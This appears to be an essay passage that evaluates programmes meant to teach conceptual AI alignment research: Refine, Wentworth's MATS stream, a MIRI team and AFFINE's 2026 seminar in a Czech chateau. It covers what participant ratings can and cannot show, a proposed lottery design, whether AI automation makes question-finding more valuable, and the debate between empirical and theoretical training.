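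The plan for the other ten weeks was a loop. A participant would propose an idea and discuss it with Shimi. If the discussion raised questions worth pursuing, the participant would work on those next. If it didn't, they would write something about the idea and start on another.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi, the programme's organiser, scores the result as 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established ones. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they had more to learn before working on alignment directly. Yet all five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

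Several alignment researchers told Shimi that Refine's participants had a deep model of the problem by the end. He also reports negative feedback and notes that some participants already worked in the field. Before the programme, two of the five had engaged deeply with the field and two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, so it is hard to tell how much of their understanding came from Refine.

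Shimi blames himself for not aiming hard enough at his target, and two of his three explanations concern whom he admitted. He had advertised on effective altruism and rationality websites, which attracted similar people, so there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thinks he should have selected harder for four traits:

- wanting to start conceptual work immediately;
- coping with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research;
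- generating one's own ideas;
- making mistakes and changing one's mind.

Every participant needed to improve on at least one of these. His third explanation is his own teaching, which consisted mostly of discussing his theories and giving feedback on ideas. In hindsight, he would have started with a quick tour of existing research, more explicit exercises, and an effort to find as many holes as possible in models of alignment. He thinks his feedback would then have been much more effective, because he would have spent less time translating ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

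He didn't run a second cohort. Aiming properly at the target would have taken more effort, MATS was expanding and seemed open to some of his ideas, and he thought his own research was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the target. Somebody has to work out what would actually solve alignment, and he suspected that training new people to find new directions just leaves this question to them.

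A later commenter thought Shimi had judged Refine too harshly. The commenter argued that even if an organiser does everything right, few participants will find a new direction, and the most common kind of success will be a variation on an existing one. If a programme like Refine succeeded with one participant in five, a group of five would still have no successes about a third of the time. Refine's result is therefore weak evidence about whether such training can work. The commenter agreed, however, that three months was clearly too short.

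### Wentworth's stream and MATS today

John Wentworth taught a group of MATS participants through workshops. One of them wrote *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a day-by-day account, so that others could do the exercises on their own. The participant reports that the exercises helped them learn and practise some skills that Wentworth thinks are useful for alignment research. They guess that he emphasises some of these skills more than other researchers would, but that many are uncontroversial.

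Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research himself, says Wentworth is the only person he knows who thought seriously about how to teach these skills and then tried it on a fairly large scale. He thinks Wentworth got a lot right but taught only a fraction of the skills a researcher needs. Neither his assessment nor the participant's account shows how the mentees did on new problems.

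At MATS, how far participants are encouraged to develop new agendas has depended largely on their mentor, so a mentee who wants to learn deconfusion probably needs to look at the particular mentor rather than the programme. After its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability, which suggests that many of its mentors wanted people who could build things. In early 2026, the alignment researcher Lucius Bushnaq said that recent MATS graduates often seemed not to have heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. This was his impression from conversations, and he wants more people to work on that case. Other programmes also offer theory mentoring. The 2026 PIBBSS summer fellowship, for example, offered a place with a mentor who works on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical approach to alignment.

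### A mentee at MIRI

Thomas Kwa worked in a small team that did theoretical alignment research with Nate Soares. The team first tried to list everything that might go wrong once an AI system reasons about its own thinking, then gradually moved to resolving particular confusions and building concrete models of how the problems arise. A mentor would probably welcome this change, since a list can keep growing without anyone understanding what its items have in common.

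Kwa felt he had much better ideas than a year earlier, but said it was unclear how much of the improvement came from Soares's way of thinking. He put the chance that this way of thinking was useful at about 15%, down from an earlier 45%, and stressed that these numbers were very rough.

The team also kept many of its ideas private, because Soares in particular worried that sharing them might help companies build more powerful AI. Kwa later concluded that the team hadn't had enough evidence for this worry and should have shared more. When a mentor asks for secrecy, fewer people can tell the mentee that an idea is confused.

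### AFFINE's plan

In its funding proposal *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), AFFINE expected no new research from the month-long seminar itself. The organisers thought it very likely that nobody would produce clearly promising research even if the seminar led to a year-long fellowship. They asked for $179,520 for the seminar, about $6,000 for each of the thirty people who eventually came.

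Mayer objected that they had no model of how to teach the skill. He thought that by "deep technical engagement" they meant studying existing literature, whereas a researcher has to notice a confusion and keep thinking when there is no obvious next step. When he taught people himself, he struggled most to get them to seriously try. They chose an easier problem that didn't matter much, or studied mathematics instead. He saw studying mathematics as an escape, because learning linear algebra may be hard but the path is clear.

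Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the programme, replied that the organisers knew about these difficulties and would put a lot of effort into passing on the skills, but didn't expect most people to acquire them. He thought participants should first learn the problem and which approaches to it predictably fail. He thought those who picked up the main points best would then be the most likely to develop the research skills over the following eleven months. The seminar is therefore partly a selection procedure. Watching people think for a month might be a good way to find talent even if the participants learned nothing, but a funder should know whether they are paying for selection or teaching.

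The organisers of AFFINE's seminar looked for strong technical skills, people who would try to do something if they thought human extinction was likely, and decent team players. Richard Ngo worried that choosing team players would exclude some of the best scientists, and said he cared much more about clear thinking than technical skill. One organiser replied that they only wanted to avoid people who were recklessly disruptive or closed-minded. Applicants didn't need to know anything about alignment, and the call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, said the organisers particularly wanted people who hadn't yet studied it in depth.

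### The seminar

The participants lived in a chateau at Hostačov, near Prague, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. According to AFFINE, each week had four days of talks and workshops and two days of activities that participants organised themselves. Participants were meant to choose a topic, read and talk about it until they understood it, and then teach it to others, often one to one. They offered explanations through an app, which also listed reading materials. For example, someone who heard quantilizers mentioned in a talk could look for a person to explain them the next day.

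AFFINE's organisers chose this model because there are few good mentors and because they thought having a mentor discourages initiative. They report that participants acquired most of their expertise from each other. Learning by teaching seems to work best when people know beforehand that they will teach, as AFFINE's participants did. But thirty newcomers can also teach each other the same mistake. One of the 19 mentors, who were there for at least some of the time, might have noticed, but the organisers don't report any check on the explanations.

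The participants found it hard to believe that nobody would judge them on output, and they kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and produce it. One participant recalls that the organisers held a compulsory meeting halfway through the month and told everyone to stop. They said people were focusing far too much on easily recognisable output and not enough on actual alignment work. The participant was very impressed and had never heard of another organiser doing this.

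The organisers say that stating the goal plainly worked in the end. They told participants that they were there for ambitious theory, not for experiments or anything else they could make much progress on in a month. The organisers cite the number of whiteboards that people filled and refilled, instead of writing papers, as a sign of success. But full whiteboards are also an output, and participants who wanted to please the organisers would have filled many of them too.

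Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, had foreseen some of this. He warned that final presentations could create pressure to have something to show, and suggested giving full credit for a talk in which the speaker describes staring at a basic question for a long time and explains why the obvious answers don't satisfy them. A mentor can easily copy this. It doesn't reward mentees for hiding their confusion, but it still produces something that another person can criticise.

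For the next seminar, the organisers want a clearer mission from the start and a curriculum that begins with the hard problems and the ways existing models fall short. They also plan workshops on skills such as Builder/Breaker, a mentor for each participant, and less scheduling. They first considered it a flaw that people who work on policy and public communication had come to a theory seminar, but changed their minds after these participants said it was much more useful to them than events about governance.

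About a month after the first seminar, AFFINE scheduled a second for January. Before then, its organisers intend to study Wentworth's MATS programme and MIRI's workshops, and to test workshops on volunteers. These tests could answer Mayer's objection better than another month in the chateau, since testing one exercise on a dozen people is much cheaper than testing a whole programme.

### What the ratings can show

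According to AFFINE, participants rated how strongly they would recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 on average a month after the seminar. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, its effect on their mental state at 8.1, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. On average, they were still in contact with 7.3 other people from the seminar. These are good results for a retreat, and the contacts may prove useful because newcomers find it hard to get feedback.

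But they can't show that anyone became better at deconfusion. The 8.6 measures how much people think their model changed, not whether it improved. Somebody who had adopted an exciting but confused theory of agency could honestly answer 10. The participants had also applied, been selected and set aside a month for alignment theory, so most were probably going to like it.

Selection could also explain impressive results later. Suppose each of the thirty people AFFINE admitted had a one in ten chance of becoming a good conceptual researcher within a few years anyway. Even if the seminar had no effect, three would succeed on average, and there would be about an 18% chance of five or more succeeding. A funder who heard about five successes would probably think the seminar had worked.

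*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* reports that the median participant in the first phase of Nanda's MATS training, which teaches empirical research, considers it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. This kind of rating is slightly better than one made without considering the alternative. But participants have to imagine that alternative, and someone who has just worked hard for several weeks has a reason to imagine something worse.

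A lottery would solve much of this problem. AFFINE received so many applications that its organisers opened an online version. If they can find sixty people they would be happy to admit to a future seminar, they could draw lots for thirty places. All sixty would write memos before and after the month, and judges who don't know who attended would assess them. With thirty people in each group, the organisers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.74 standard deviations. This is almost three times the average effect in the trials of debiasing lessons, so they would probably need to combine results from several seminars.

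The organisers believe they freed participants to think without worrying about output, which was their main aim, but admit they couldn't measure this. A mentor can measure something closer to whether a mentee has become less confused, even if the organisers are right that nobody can measure how freely a person thinks.

### Whether AI makes the skill more valuable

AFFINE's organisers argue that finding the right questions will be the decisive research skill as AI systems take over well-specified problems. One reason they give is that developers can more easily reward a system for solving a problem with a checkable answer, so AI should keep improving faster at such problems than at ones nobody has managed to state. The other is that it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work you couldn't do yourself, so people who leave alignment research to AI systems may not notice when it goes wrong.

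Some evidence from 2026 supports them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction, while "people still set our research priorities".

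Neither source shows that finding questions is the scarce skill. In the two case studies, people supplied the questions, and the agents still failed to produce acceptable research. The agents may have lacked judgement, but not necessarily the kind AFFINE wants to teach. OpenAI's statement describes how the company divides the work. People might set the priorities because the systems would do it badly, or because the company wouldn't want to hand over that decision anyway.

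The reason about evaluation is only partly convincing. Mentees can check a language model's counterexamples, even ones they would never have found, but this doesn't help them much to decide whether a whole framing of a problem leaves out something important. A mentor who accepts AFFINE's argument should therefore have mentees practise judging framings from other people and AI systems, as well as inventing their own.

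Time is another difficulty, because Benson-Tilsen thinks learning to approach the core problems probably takes several years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about fourteen months after AFFINE's second seminar. That target may slip, but others also expect rapid change. Zvi's *AI #193* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its AI may very soon make progress dramatically faster. Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research as it already has mathematics (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). A mentee who starts now could become good at finding questions at about the same time as AI systems do.

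But some people who expect a lot of automation still put money and effort into theory. Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail. Resolution, a new organisation that wants to combine automated alignment research with theoretical understanding, had raised $160 million by August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

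In *The Curve Bends You*, Zvi fiercely criticises the plan to hand alignment research to AI systems, arguing that their mistakes would grow at every step. If companies do so anyway, they will need people who can recognise a confused answer.

### The case for empirical work

Some researchers would rather train people to do experiments. Kwa doubted that deconfusion was what alignment lacked most, and gave an example from biology. In the mid-twentieth century, John von Neumann worked out from first principles that hereditary information must be digital, but got no further. Researchers needed X-ray images of crystals to find the structure of DNA. Neuroscientists had told Kwa that a way to measure individual neurons would help them more than a theoretical breakthrough, and AI researchers can already measure every artificial neuron in a network.

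A commenter who had studied neuroscience drew the opposite lesson. Neuroscientists have collected ever finer data for a century, and many agree that they still understand very little. The commenter had once tried to find out whether the whole neocortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Almost none of the huge number of papers on its structure helped, because nobody knew how the structure related to the function. As for DNA, Erwin Schrödinger had argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be stable like a crystal, but without a repeating pattern, so that it could store information, and this argument helped guide the people who found the molecule.

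Kwa accepted the correction about Schrödinger and agreed that theory guides experiments early in a field's history. He thinks the returns to each kind of work fall as people do more of it. To him, AI is a strange case because researchers are still confused about basic concepts such as agency, which favours deconfusion, but machine learning is already a huge field that advances mainly through engineering. He also thinks alignment needs theory even if building powerful AI doesn't. Nobody knows whether a simple theory of intelligence exists.

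Another practical advantage of empirical training is that people who don't go far still produce something. Most people in the first phase of Neel Nanda's training don't reach the second, but with his help, eight to ten people who didn't advance in one cohort wrote papers based on their short projects. A mentee who spends the same weeks on the meaning of "agency" may have nothing others can use.

However, this advantage can distort what people choose to study. Sandy Tanwisuth, who has worked with several alignment organisations, supports empirical programmes but fears that the field will concentrate on what it can measure now and neglect more exploratory work. Tanwisuth felt that pressure to produce measurable results had harmed their own research. They want separate programmes for empirical and exploratory work.
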